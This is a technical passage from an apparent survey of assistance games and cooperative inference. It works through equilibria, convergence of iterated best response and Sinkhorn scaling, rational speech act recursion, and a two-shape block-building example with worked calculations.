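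When choices are continuous, the policies may also never settle, because the reward could keep rising by ever smaller amounts while the policies keep moving. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) addresses this in its analysis of iterated best response with a lemma about strongly concave functions, which curve downwards at a rate of at least ρ. For such a function, the squared distance from any point to the maximum is at most 2/ρ times the difference between the maximum value and the value at that point. So if a player's payoff is strongly concave, a best response that barely raises the payoff also barely changes the policy.

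### A stable pair that learns nothing

An equilibrium can be far worse than the inverted code. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and N objects, one for each goal. The human sends one of N signals, none of which carries a penalty, and the assistant then fetches an object. Both receive 1 if the object matches the goal and 0 otherwise. At a joint optimum, each goal has its own signal and both always receive 1.

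Suppose the human picks her signal at random, regardless of which object she wants. The signal then carries no information about her goal, so the assistant's belief stays at the prior. Each object is right with probability 1/N, so always fetching the first one is a best response. Given that assistant, no signal changes the outcome, so signalling at random is also a best response. This pair of policies is an equilibrium, but its expected reward is 1/N of the optimum. That fraction shrinks toward zero as the number of goals N grows, so reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee any fixed share of the achievable reward.

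The pair can get stuck at a partial code, somewhere between silence and a full code. Suppose N = 3, the objects are A, B and C, and the assistant answers signals 1 and 2 with A and signal 3 with B. A human who wants C can't get it, so all three signals are equally good to her. If she always splits her choices evenly among equally good signals, she sends signal 2 half the time when she wants A and a third of the time when she wants C. Signal 2 is therefore more likely to mean A, so the assistant keeps answering it with A. It keeps its other two answers for the same reason, and the pair's success rate stays at 2/3, with two signals for A and none for C.

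### Both players updating at once

The proof that reward rises relies on only one player changing policy at a time. Suppose that in the button game the human presses the colour she wants and the assistant fetches the colour she didn't press, so they earn 0. If both switch at the same time to a best response to the other's current policy, she starts pressing the colour she doesn't want and the assistant starts fetching the colour pressed, so they earn −0.2. At the next update, both switch back. The reward alternates between 0 and −0.2 for as long as they update simultaneously, because each player responds to a policy that the other is about to abandon.

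Taking turns fixes the mismatch in one step, but the order of moves decides which equilibrium they reach. If the assistant moves first, it switches to her direct code and they earn 1. If she moves first, she switches to the assistant's crossed code and they earn 0.8.

Simultaneous updating in effect runs two alternating sequences at once. In one, the best response to the direct human is the direct assistant, and the best response to that assistant is the direct human again. The crossed policies form a second loop in the same way. The two policies in either loop would work well together, but they are never paired, because at every step the human's policy comes from one sequence and the assistant's from the other.

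This matters little to an engineer who computes the levels on paper, because nothing forces both policies to change at once. It matters more when real people adapt to a product while its developer retrains it on their past behaviour. A little inertia helps because the players no longer always switch together. If each switches with probability 1/2 at each update, exactly one of them switches half the time, so the mismatch lasts two updates on average. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues model a human who rarely changes her policy and an assistant that adapts quickly to each change.

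### The starting human selects the equilibrium

In the supplies game, it is possible to calculate how much the starting policy matters. Take a human who makes two items of the kind she prefers with probability q, and two of the other kind otherwise. At q = 1 she is H0. When the assistant sees two paperclips, its mean for θ is

q × 3/4 + (1 − q) × 1/4 = 1/4 + q/2.

The assistant makes 90 paperclips if this mean is above 5/9, which requires q to be above 11/18, and 90 staples if the mean is below 4/9, which requires q to be below 7/18. We assume that it responds to one of each, which this human never makes, by making 50 of each.

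| Starting human | Assistant's answer to two paperclips | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| q above 11/18 (0.61) | 90 paperclips | 69.27 |
| q between 7/18 and 11/18 | 50 of each | 69.27 |
| q below 7/18 (0.39) | 90 staples | 68.28 |

In the middle row, the assistant makes 50 of each item whatever the human makes. Her choice then affects only her own two items, so she makes the kind she prefers. This is H0's policy, and the recursion continues from there to the joint optimum. The process can therefore recover from a human who chooses at random in the supplies game, but it gets stuck there in the signalling game. In the supplies game, her items have value of their own, so she has a reason to choose differently for different goals even when the assistant ignores her choice.

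This is a major reason to start from literal behaviour. The consequences of H0's actions tie them to her goal even before anyone has agreed on a code. An engineer can also estimate H0 from how people behaved before the assistant existed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add the practical reason that standard inverse reinforcement learning already produces a literal assistant.

However, the literal start doesn't help when signals have no direct effect on reward. H0 then has no reason to prefer any signal, so if she is modelled as Boltzmann-rational, she sends each with equal probability, which is the no-information equilibrium. In such a game, the literal start has to be based on something else, such as the conventional meanings of words.

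H0's actions can also be uninformative when signalling reduces the reward. Suppose the human wants a blue or a red object with equal probability and has two buttons, one with no penalty and one that reduces the reward by 0.1. H0 always presses the button with no penalty, which reveals nothing about the colour she wants and gives R1 no reason to link the penalised button to either colour. If R1 fetches the blue object whichever button she presses, H2 has no reason to use the penalised button, and the pair's expected reward stays at 0.5. If that button meant "red", the expected reward would be (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. The pair gets stuck for a different reason in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, where a literal assistant with a strong enough prior builds the wrong shape whatever the human does.

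### Ways out

Small amounts of noise move the pair out of the no-information equilibrium. Suppose the human sends the signal that matches her goal with probability 1/N + ε and each of the others slightly less often. The assistant's exact best response is then to pursue whichever goal matches the signal. This raises the reward only to 1/N + ε, but the human's next best response is to always send the matching signal, which raises the reward to 1.

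Noise in the human's choices doesn't help with the costly button if she presses it by mistake equally often under both goals. The way the assistant breaks ties does help. H0 never presses that button, so any answer to it is a best response to her, as is any answer to "one of each" in the supplies game. The assistant therefore loses nothing by giving different answers to different actions whenever it is indifferent, and H2 can then choose her action for the answer it gets. The same rule turns the no-information equilibrium of the signalling game into a full code within one further step.

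Neither remedy works on the inverted code. Each player would do strictly worse by deviating alone, and by the calculation above, the assistant still returns to the code if the human shows the product she really prefers in fewer than 7 cases out of 18.

The usual remedy for such traps is to run the procedure from several starting policies and keep the best result. Researchers who plan for teams of robots or software agents have done this with a method almost the same as iterated best response. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) presents the method, JESP (Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies), for teams whose members share a reward but each see only part of the situation. JESP optimises one agent's policy while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next agent, until no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy. *Solving infinite-horizon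 Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) extends JESP to tasks without a fixed end.

Nair and colleagues test JESP on a game in which two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and riches behind the other. At each step, an agent can open either door or listen for the tiger, and listening gives the right answer 85% of the time if both agents listen. In one version with two steps, JESP sometimes stops short of the optimum. The reward table shows why:

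- If both agents listen, the team gets −2.
- If one listens while the other opens a door, the team gets 9 for the safe door and −101 for the tiger's.
- If both open the right-hand door, the team gets 20 when it is safe and 0 when the tiger is there.

Two agents who only listen earn −4 over two steps. If one of them listens once and then opens the door that seems safe, the second step is worth 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5 on average, worse than the −2 for listening again. Opening a door without listening first averages −46. So neither agent can do better by changing its own policy while the other keeps listening. But if both open the right-hand door twice, they average 10 per step, or 20 in total, which is the best any pair can do. Nair and colleagues report that random restarts find the optimal policies.

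Restarts work less well as the number of possible codes grows. In the signalling game with N goals, if the starting assistant answers each signal with a random object and the human splits ties evenly as before, the process keeps the assistant's initial code. It therefore reaches the optimum only if the random answers are all different, which has probability N!/N^N. For three goals this is 2/9, so a handful of restarts will probably succeed. For ten goals it is about 1 in 2,756, although a random start already earns about 0.65 on average.

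A different search avoids some of these traps by scoring each change to the assistant after the human has responded to it. In the partial code for A, B and C, the assistant could read signal 2 as C instead of A. If the human's policy stays fixed, this change lowers the average reward from 12/18 to 11/18, because she sends signal 2 more often when she wants A than when she wants C. Iterated best response therefore rejects it. If she responds to the new assistant first, she uses signal 1 for A and signal 2 for C, and the pair earns 1.

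Ananthakrishnan and colleagues base their algorithms on this kind of scoring. The human's best response to a given assistant is easy to find in their one-step game, so they search only over assistant policies and score each one together with the human who responds best to it. The best-scoring pair is the joint optimum by definition, though for complexity reasons no fast algorithm is likely to find it in every game. Changing one of the assistant's answers at a time can still fail under this scoring. In the supplies game, the inverted assistant has two wrong answers, and both have to change together. Correcting only its response to two paperclips lowers the reward from 68.28 to about 60.1, even after the human adjusts, because no demonstration would then lead to 90 staples.

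All these searches assume that whoever finds a good pair of policies can put both into use. Nair and colleagues explicitly say that their agents never have to choose among optima, because a central planner has already chosen for them. A user has no such planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote, citing Craig Boutilier's 1999 work on coordination among several optimal policies, and leave it to future research.

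The signalling game shows how much the players can lose by failing to coordinate. With N goals there are N! perfect codes, all worth 1. If the human and the assistant each pick one independently at random, then on average exactly one goal out of N gets the right object. Their expected score is therefore 1/N, the same as if they exchanged no information. More computing power can't close this gap, because all the codes are equally good. The players need a common starting point that each can work out separately, and H0 provides one in games where her actions already differ from goal to goal.

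## Noisy best responses and the speed of convergence

An exact best response can change abruptly when θ changes slightly. In the supplies game, H2 makes two paperclips if θ is just above 51/92 and one of each if it is just below, although the two choices are worth almost the same near that point. People are less consistent, so models of them usually give better actions a higher probability instead of always choosing the best one. With these models, the recursion can take many rounds to reach a code that exact best responses reach in one, and the expected reward can fall along the way.

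### Two rules for noisy choice

For the Boltzmann-rational human, Fisac and colleagues write the probability of action a as

π_H(a | s, b; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a; θ)),

where Q is the total reward the pair can expect after a, given the state and the assistant's belief. This is a case of Luce's choice rule, in which every option has a score and people choose each option with probability proportional to its score. Qu, Galichon and colleagues (2023), in *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling*, trace the rule mainly to one axiom: the relative chances of choosing one option or another don't depend on what else is available.

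The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so the same human is more accurate when more is at stake. In the supplies game with β = 1, H0 compares options worth at most 2, and at θ = 0.9 she makes two paperclips only 61% of the time. After seeing two paperclips, R1 puts the mean of θ at about 0.645, which is still high enough for it to make 90 paperclips, so its policy is the same as before. H2 compares totals of up to 92 and rarely makes a mistake except near her switching points. H0 and R1 earn about 56.8 on average, while H2 and R1 earn about 69.2. The step from H0 to H2 therefore adds more than 12, compared with only 0.27 when choices are exact. Nearly all of this larger gain arises because a human who looks ahead sees how much her choice matters.

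In a cooking game with four recipes, Fisac and colleagues compute how often the pair makes the right meal at different values of β. When the human is pedagogic and the assistant interprets her that way, they succeed 29% of the time at β = 1, 70% at β = 2.5 and 97% at β = 5. The literal pair succeeds 24%, 38% and 46% of the time at the same values. Teaching therefore helps little at low β, where the human's choices are nearly random.

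A second noisy rule comes from research on how people teach. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, define cooperative inference as a pair of equations, one for a teacher and one for a learner. In the terms used here, with every goal equally likely and no prior preference among actions, they are

- assistant: b(θ | a) ∝ π_H(a | θ);
- human: π_H(a | θ) ∝ b(θ | a).

The assistant forms its beliefs by rescaling the human's action probabilities so that, for each action, they add up to 1 over the goals. The human then gets her next action probabilities by rescaling those beliefs so that, for each goal, they add up to 1 over the actions. Since exp(log b) = b, she is a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 who values an action at the logarithm of the assistant's resulting belief in her true goal. She never takes an action that would rule out her goal, because the logarithm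 of zero is minus infinity.

The payoff here is the accuracy of the assistant's inference. Milli and Dragan treat this as a variant of learning from demonstrations, in which the assistant reports the goal instead of acting on it. These two equations do not include any reward or penalty from the action itself.

### Grass and pavement, round by round

Milli and Dragan's grass example shows how slowly this recursion can converge. The person always takes the pavement when walking on the grass is forbidden. Let p be the probability that she takes the pavement when walking on the grass is allowed. For the literal human, p = 1/2.

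If the robot sees her on the pavement, it gives "grass is fine" a weight of p and "keep off" a weight of 1, so its belief in "keep off" is 1/(1 + p) and its belief in "grass is fine" is p/(1 + p). If it sees her on the grass, it is certain that grass is fine.

Now the human responds. If grass is fine, walking on it has a score of 1 and the pavement has a score of p/(1 + p). Her new probability of taking the pavement is

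p′ = [p/(1 + p)] / [1 + p/(1 + p)] = p/(1 + 2p).

If grass is forbidden, walking on it has a score of 0, so she still always takes the pavement. Taking the reciprocal of both sides gives

1/p′ = 1/p + 2.

So 1/p rises by exactly 2 in each round, from 2 to 4, 6 and 8.

| Human | Takes the pavement when grass is fine | Assistant | Believes "keep off" after seeing pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | 1/2 | R1 | 2/3 |
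| H2 | 1/4 | R3 | 4/5 |
| H4 | 1/6 | R5 | 6/7 |
| H6 | 1/8 | R7 | 8/9 |

In general, Hn takes the pavement with probability 1/(n + 2). That probability reaches 1/100 at H98 and 1/1000 at H998, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many levels. Convergence is slow because, once p is small, the belief p/(1 + p) is almost equal to p. The human then gives the misleading signal nearly as often as the robot already expects.

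With exact best responses, the iteration converges immediately. H2 always walks on the grass when doing so is fine, so R3 interprets walking on the pavement as "keep off the grass", and later rounds change nothing.

Even in the slow version, most of the benefit comes early. If the robot acts on the goal it considers most likely, it errs only when grass is fine and she takes the pavement. With both goals equally likely, this happens with probability p/2, which is 1/4, 1/8, 1/12 and 1/16 for the four humans in the table. The first round halves the error rate.

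Even with exact choices, the assistant may have to respond once more before each lesson identifies a single goal. An example adapted from Yang and colleagues has three goals and three possible lessons. The first lesson fits only goal 1, the second fits goals 1 and 2, and the third fits all three. A literal learner divides its belief equally among the goals that fit. If the teacher picks the best lesson for each goal, this learner's belief in the true goal is 1 for goal 1, 1/2 for goal 2 and 1/3 for goal 3, an average of 0.611. The learner identifies every goal with certainty only when it takes into account how the teacher chose.

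### Alternating matrix scaling

The recursion is easier to analyse as an operation on a table with a row for each action and a column for each goal. Here is H0 in the grass example:

| | Grass is fine | Keep off |
|---|---|---|
| **Walks on grass** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Takes the pavement** | 1/2 | 1 |

Each column adds up to 1 because it lists the probabilities of the actions a human with that goal might take. Dividing each row by its sum gives the assistant's beliefs, and dividing each column of the result by its sum gives the next model of the human. Repeating these two steps is Sinkhorn's algorithm, a standard way to rescale a table of non-negative numbers so that its rows and columns have prescribed sums. Qu and colleagues note that researchers in different fields discovered it independently, which is why statisticians call it iterative proportional fitting and economists call it the RAS method.

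Yang and colleagues use this connection to prove that cooperative inference converges for any square table with at least one positive diagonal, meaning a set of positive entries with exactly one in each row and column. Their proof tracks the product of the entries on such a diagonal. After the rows are scaled, each of the n rows adds up to 1, so the column sums average 1 and their product is at most 1. Scaling the columns divides the diagonal's product by the product of the column sums, so it can't lower the diagonal's product. The same argument applies when the rows are scaled after the columns. Since the diagonal's product never falls and never exceeds 1, it must converge. In the grass table, the only positive diagonal pairs grass with "grass is fine" and pavement with "keep off", and its product runs 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and so on.

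They also show that the limit is a perfect code exactly when the table has only one positive diagonal. The grass table meets this condition because of its single zero. The theorem covers only tables with as many actions as goals. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) proves convergence for tables of any shape, provided that no row or column is empty.

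How fast the table converges depends on whether all its positive entries stay positive in the limit. Qu and colleagues show that if finite row and column multipliers can turn the starting table into its limit, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. Otherwise convergence is slower. The grass table is a slower case because one entry has to go from 1/2 to 0, which no finite multipliers can do. In *Sharp O(1/k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis*, Wang (2026) proves that in such cases the error after k steps is at most a constant divided by k. An earlier result, which Wang credits to Qu and colleagues, shows that the error can't shrink any faster when an initially positive entry vanishes in the limit. The error in the grass table therefore shrinks at a rate of order 1/k.

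An engineer who needs only the limit can reach it faster. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto point out that, in a square table, entries that lie on no positive diagonal don't affect the limit. Standard graph methods can find these entries. In the grass table, the only one is the probability of taking the pavement when grass is fine. If the engineer sets it to zero first, a single round gives the perfect code. This shortcut doesn't help an engineer who uses H2 or H4 as a model of a real person, because those policies depend on the entry.

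### One slip in a hundred

The perfect limit depends on the zero being exactly zero. Suppose the literal human walks on forbidden grass by mistake 1% of the time. The table now has two positive diagonals, so the limit can't be perfect. Scaling a row or column multiplies both diagonal products by the same factor, so their ratio stays where it started, at (0.5 × 0.99)/(0.5 × 0.01) = 99. In the limit, each goal's own signal has the same probability s, with

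(s/(1 − s))² = 99,

which gives s ≈ 0.909. A slip of 1% at the start has become an error rate of about 9% for both goals. Convergence is faster, because each round now removes about a third of the remaining distance to the limit.

With a slip rate of 0.01%, the limiting error rate is about 1%. The limit approaches the perfect code as slips become rarer, in line with a continuity theorem that Wang, Paranamana and Shafto cite. But they warn that the change in the limit isn't always bounded by a fixed multiple of the change in the table. In this example, the change in the limit grows roughly with the square root of the slip rate.

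The result also shows that a model of pure inference leaves out how much the human cares about the grass itself. After enough rounds, a human who knew that grass was forbidden and initially stayed off it 99% of the time would walk on it 9% of the time. Under the recursion this is a reasonable use of a signal, but a human who cared about the grass would not consider it reasonable.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, fit cooperative inference into a larger family and extend it to arbitrary priors over goals and actions. They describe communication as a transport problem of moving probability from goals to actions as efficiently as possible, with a bonus for spreading it out. The larger the parameter λ, the less this bonus counts. They raise every entry of the starting table to the power λ, then scale rows and columns as before. Cooperative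 inference is the case λ = 1, and a very large λ produces nearly deterministic codes.

Greedier codes carry more information but fail more easily when the players disagree about the starting table. Suppose the human believes that blue means goal A with probability 0.51 and goal B with probability 0.49, and red the reverse, while the assistant has the two numbers swapped. At λ = 1, the signals are almost useless, and the assistant gets the right goal about half the time. As λ grows, the players become certain of opposite codes, and the success rate falls to zero. Simulations by Wang, Wang and colleagues show a milder version of this effect in random tables with 50 rows and columns, where disagreement does more harm as λ increases.

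In other simulations, running the scaling to convergence withstood disagreement better than stopping after one step. Those tests used random tables of up to 400 rows and columns and altered 3% of the entries for one player. They don't show that deeper recursion is safer with people, because both simulated players always reason to the same depth.

### What the recursion raises

The rational speech act model is the best-known noisy recursion in the study of language. A speaker wants a listener to identify one of several meanings and chooses among utterances. In the terms of an assistance game, the speaker is the human, the listener is the assistant and the meaning is the goal. The listener applies Bayes' rule. The speaker chooses an utterance u for meaning m with probability proportional to exp(αV), where

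V(m, u) = log L(m | u) − C(u).

L(m | u) is the listener's belief in m after hearing u, C(u) is the cost of the utterance, and α has the same role as β. With α = 1 and no costs, this is cooperative inference with a uniform prior over actions. Unlike λ, which sharpens the starting table once, α applies in every round.

Many researchers expected this recursion to raise the expected value of V at every depth, since the speaker favours useful utterances. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, prove that it raises something else:

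G = H(U | M) + α · E[V].

H(U | M), the entropy of the speaker's choices, measures how unpredictable her utterance is once the meaning is known. The speaker's rule maximises G against the current listener, and Bayes' rule maximises G against the current speaker, so G can never fall. The listener's step doesn't affect the entropy term, so it can't lower E[V], but the speaker's step can lower E[V] if it raises the entropy enough to compensate.

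A game with two goals and two signals is enough to show this. Suppose the human sends the matching signal 90% of the time and the assistant knows it. Let α = 1/2, set all costs to zero, and use natural logarithms.

| | Sends the matching signal | Entropy | E[V] | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 0.325 | −0.325 | 0.163 |
| After the human responds | 75% | 0.562 | −0.655 | 0.235 |
| After the assistant responds | 75% | 0.562 | −0.562 | 0.281 |

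G rises at both steps, but the code gets worse. The next humans send the matching signal 63% and then 57% of the time, and the signalling eventually becomes random. This happens because each round raises the odds of the matching signal to the power α. With α = 1/2, the odds of 9 become 3, then 1.73. With α = 1, they never change. With α = 2, they become 81, which is a probability of 98.8%.

Zaslavsky and colleagues prove more generally that random speech maximises G when α is below 1, and a perfect code maximises it when α is above 1. This holds when there are as many utterances as equally likely meanings, no costs, and no utterance that rules a meaning out. They suggest that earlier simulations did not show the possible fall in E[V] because they usually started from speakers already close to random.

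In the grass example, the person's choice can't become completely uninformative, because a person who knows that grass is forbidden never walks on it. With α = 1/2, the probability of taking the pavement when grass is fine runs 0.5, 0.366, 0.341 and settles at 1/3, so a robot that sees the person take the pavement never assigns "keep off" a probability above 3/4. With α = 2, the same probability runs 1/2, 1/10, 1/122, 1/15,130. α = 1, where the series falls slowly, is exactly the boundary between a code that stays imperfect and one that sharpens very quickly. E[V] can't fall at any α here because H0 is already as random as the rules allow, a condition that Zaslavsky and colleagues identify as sufficient.

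Too many signals can lower the success rate even at α = 1. Suppose the human has one clear signal for each of two goals and a third signal that carries no information about her goal. She sends the third signal 1% of the time, whatever her goal, so the assistant is right 99.5% of the time. For a human who wants A, the clear signal for A has a score of 1 and the uninformative signal has a score of 1/2. By Luce's rule, she now sends the uninformative signal a third of the time, and the success rate drops to 83%. It stays there because the assistant interprets the three signals exactly as before.

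Zaslavsky and colleagues object to this pull towards random speech and propose multiplying each utterance's score by how often the speaker has been using it overall. In the three-signal example with α = 1, this keeps the empty signal at 1%. The corrected model does about as well as the original on data from an experiment in which people guessed which of three faces a speaker meant; the best versions of the two have correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 with people's answers. For nearly every setting, the fit improves over the first few rounds and then gets worse, so the limit of the recursion is not the best description of these listeners.

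### Keeping the upward chain

The quantity G is a potential of the kind described earlier, where the human maximises the shared reward minus a penalty for effort, which here is the effort of choosing precisely. The same reasoning covers an assistance game in which a Boltzmann-rational human acts once and the assistant then gives an exact best response. Her policy maximises J plus her entropy divided by β, and the assistant's response never lowers J and doesn't affect her entropy, so the sum never falls.

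Entropy is between zero and log n for a human with n actions, so J can never fall more than (log n)/β below its starting value, however many rounds follow. Suppose the human has two signals, the assistant fetches the object she signals, and the right object is worth 1. If she is 90% accurate at first and then switches to a Boltzmann response with β = 1, her accuracy falls to 73%. At β = 10, the limit on the total loss is about 0.07. Noise can also be useful, for example as a tie-breaker in the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac.

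Milli and Dragan instead use the weaker condition mentioned earlier, under which the human need only do no worse than before with the current assistant:

J(H2, R1) ≥ J(H0, R1), J(H4, R3) ≥ J(H2, R3), and so on.

A human's new policy is an improving response if it does at least as well as her previous policy against the assistant's current one. Improving responses are enough to keep the shared reward from falling at the human's steps, because the proof only used the fact that H2 did no worse than H0 against R1, not that H2 was the best policy against R1. The reward doesn't fall at the assistant's steps either, because the assistant still best-responds exactly. The human can therefore be irrational in any way, as long as each new policy is an improving response.

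The noisy human in the original grass example gives an improving response. With R1 acting on the most likely goal, replacing H0 with H2 cuts the error rate from 1/4 to 1/8. But a noisy rule doesn't always improve the result. The human of cooperative inference, which Milli and Dragan use as their example of a pedagogic human, lowers the success rate from 99.5% to 83% in the three-signal game. An engineer who assumes an improving response therefore has to check that assumption for the specific game and noise level.

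The condition is also too weak to guarantee an equilibrium. A human who never changes her policy satisfies it, and so does one who improves by ever smaller steps. For example, when grass is fine, she might take the pavement with probability 1/2, then 3/8, then 5/16, approaching 1/4 even though the best value is 0. The upward chain would still hold if the assistant also only improved at each step. Milli and Dragan require an exact best response from the assistant because they also want to rank the case in which it misreads a literal human.

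## Games in which one round reaches the joint optimum

One round was enough in the supplies game, but only a calculation for that game showed this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give conditions under which one round is always enough. If every goal has its own signalling actions, and using them doesn't reduce the reward, then H2 and R3 form a joint optimum. Their example is a game with toy blocks, where exact best responses can get stuck for some priors.

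### Two shapes from four blocks

A human and a robot take turns adding blocks until they have built one of two shapes. The human doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces. The robot can't infer her goal from her first block, because both shapes start with a block on the ground. The robot puts the second block on top of it, which also fits both shapes. Each player then has one block left and can place it at the side of the stack or on top.

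The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Every correct placement is worth 1 and every incorrect one −1, which gives these joint rewards:

| | Low shape, robot: side | Low shape, robot: top | Tall shape, robot: side | Tall shape, robot: top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: side** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Human: top** | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

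The human moves first and the robot sees her move. Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the low shape. The oracle value is 2 for both goals.

### Planning as if the goal were about to be revealed

As before, H0, R1 and H2 are Boltzmann-rational, here with a parameter β_H for the human and β_R for R1, while R3 always takes the best action. H0 values each action at the reward she would get by finishing the task alone. The other levels plan for two players, so they need a value for the rest of the game after the current step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get one by assuming that the robot will know the goal from the next step on:

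Q_O(s, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ E[V_O(s′; θ)].

Here V_O is the oracle value from the next state. Computing it takes one ordinary plan per goal and doesn't involve beliefs. R1 and R3 each value a reply by averaging Q_O over their own belief after her move. H2 values each of her actions by averaging Q_O over R1's possible replies.

In single-player planning with hidden information, this shortcut is called QMDP. It is optimistic because it assumes the goal will be known after one step, when it may stay hidden for longer. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure which object to fetch, fetching the right one earns a reward of 1, and each step of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. Under QMDP, waiting is worth 0.9 and fetching now is worth 0.7, so the assistant waits. If the human has nothing more to show, the assistant repeats the calculation at the next step and waits again.

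Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, used the shortcut for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. They acknowledge that such an assistant never gathers information on purpose, but the joystick supplies evidence all the time anyway. Their assistant is an R1, since they assume that the user doesn't take the robot's help into account. In a task where users speared a bite of food, it moved the fork towards all the likely bites at once. People finished faster and with less joystick input than with a method that helped only once it had predicted one goal with enough confidence, which was 31% of the time.

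Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a different justification. In the games they single out, the human's first action reveals the goal, so the optimistic assumption is correct. The block game doesn't test this part of the argument because it ends after the two placements, with nothing left to plan.

### The inference ceiling

When H0 wants the low shape, she has to place her block at the side. When she wants the tall shape, either placement is equally good, so with a large β_H she chooses each half the time. If the robot sees her place a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives R1 a belief in the low shape of

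b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

The calculation is the same as in the grass example. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, since even a perfectly rational one who wants the tall shape uses the side half the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit the inference ceiling.

For any two goals, suppose the action she takes is optimal for both, the true goal has k optimal actions and the other has m. As β_H grows, H0 takes that action with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other. R1's belief in the true goal then approaches

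m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)),

where b is now the prior for the true goal. This is below 1 for every prior below 1. If both goals have exactly the same optimal actions, the belief doesn't move at all, which is what happens with the first block. With more than two goals, each goal for which the action is optimal keeps a weight equal to its prior divided by its number of optimal actions.

After she has used the side, R1 believes in the low shape with probability p. Placing its own block at the side is then worth 2p, and placing it on top is worth 2(1 − p), so R1 uses the side only if p is above 1/2. The ceiling on p reaches 1/2 only at a prior of 1/3. If she has placed her block on top, R1 gets exactly 2 more by placing its block at the side than by placing it on top, whatever it believes.

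If b is below 1/3, R1 answers "side" with "top" and "top" with "side". Both sequences finish the tall shape. A human who wants the low shape can't prevent this, even if R1's prior gave her goal a probability of 30%.

The ceiling limits what the robot can learn from one observation. Each time she chooses the side, the odds of the low shape double. If the robot carried its belief over from one building task to the next and her goal stayed the same, four observations would raise a prior of 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) to 0.64 (odds of 16 to 9). She would get the wrong shape the first three times. Where two goals share all their optimal actions, repetition wouldn't help.

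The threshold of 1/3 also depends on how the model counts actions. If the robot treated a stack's four sides as separate actions, an H0 who wanted the tall shape would use one of the sides 80% of the time and the top 20%, and the threshold would rise to 4/9. In general, the threshold is q/(1 + q), where q is the probability that a human who wants the tall shape uses a side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat equivalent placements as a single action to avoid this distortion.

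Some evidence supports merging similar options. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. With two more routes added on the right, 41% of another group went left, whereas a Boltzmann model that counted every route separately predicted 23%. People in this experiment seem to have chosen mostly between left and right, so a model that merges similar routes describes them better. But a designer would still have to measure q, because people who are indifferent between side and top may not use them equally often.

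### How exact responses get stuck

If b is above 1/3, R1 always places its block at the side. The human then gets 2 by using the side when they want the low shape or the top when they want the tall shape, and 0 for the other choice. H2 therefore uses a different action for each goal, and the pair earns the oracle value.

If b is below 1/3, R1's reply cancels her choice. She gets 0 with either action when she wants the low shape and 2 with either when she wants the tall one. Every policy is now a best response, including the one she already has. If she keeps H0's policy, the next assistant is R1 again. If she tosses a coin under both goals, which is what a Boltzmann rule does with exact ties, her action carries no information, so the assistant keeps its prior and still builds the tall shape. The recursion has stalled at an equilibrium worth

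0·b + 2·(1 − b) = 2(1 − b),

compared with 2 at the joint optimum. At b = 0.3 that is 1.4. The loss falls entirely on people who want the low shape, who get 0 every time.

The pair can fall short of the joint optimum even when she uses different actions for different goals. In another equilibrium, she uses the top when she wants the low shape and the side when she wants the tall one. The robot then knows her goal, but her own block is already in the wrong place when she wants the low shape, so the pair still earns 2(1 − b).

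### Why a noisy R1 breaks the tie

Now let R1 make mistakes. Write x for the probability that it answers "side" with "side", and y for the probability that it answers "top" with "top". From the rewards above, H2's values are:

| | Human: side | Human: top |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants the low shape** | 2x | −2y |
| **She wants the tall shape** | 2(1 − x) | 2(1 − y) |

When she wants the low shape, the side is better by 2(x + y). When she wants the tall shape, the top is better by 2(x − y), provided x is greater than y.

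Because R1 is less certain of its best move after "side", x is always greater than y. After "top", R1 expects a second block on top to earn 2 less than one at the side. After "side", if b is below 1/3, it expects a second block at the side to earn κ = 2 − 4p less than one on top, and κ is below 2 for any positive prior. A Boltzmann-rational player makes a mistake more often when it expects to lose less reward by it. A human who wants the tall shape therefore avoids the side, where R1 is more likely to spoil her plan. A human who wants the low shape chooses the side because she needs R1 to make a mistake.

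At b = 0.1 and β_R = 1, the ceiling is 0.18, x is about 0.22 and y about 0.12. The side is better by 0.68 for the low shape, and the top is better by 0.20 for the tall shape. A perfectly rational H2 acts on even the smallest difference, so she uses the side only for the low shape and the top only for the tall one. R3 can then infer her goal with certainty from one block. R3 is the robot that actually places the blocks, and it makes no deliberate mistakes. The noisy R1 exists only in R3's planning.

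If H2 is not perfectly rational, the size of these differences matters. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out how fast β_H must grow for R3 to approach certainty as R1 becomes either very precise or very random:

- As β_R grows with b below 1/3, both differences shrink like 2·exp(−κβ_R), so β_H has to grow faster than exp(κβ_R).
- As β_R approaches zero, the difference for the tall shape shrinks like 2pβ_R, so β_H has to grow faster than 1/β_R.

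For priors of 1/3 or more, a precise R1 requires no exponential growth.

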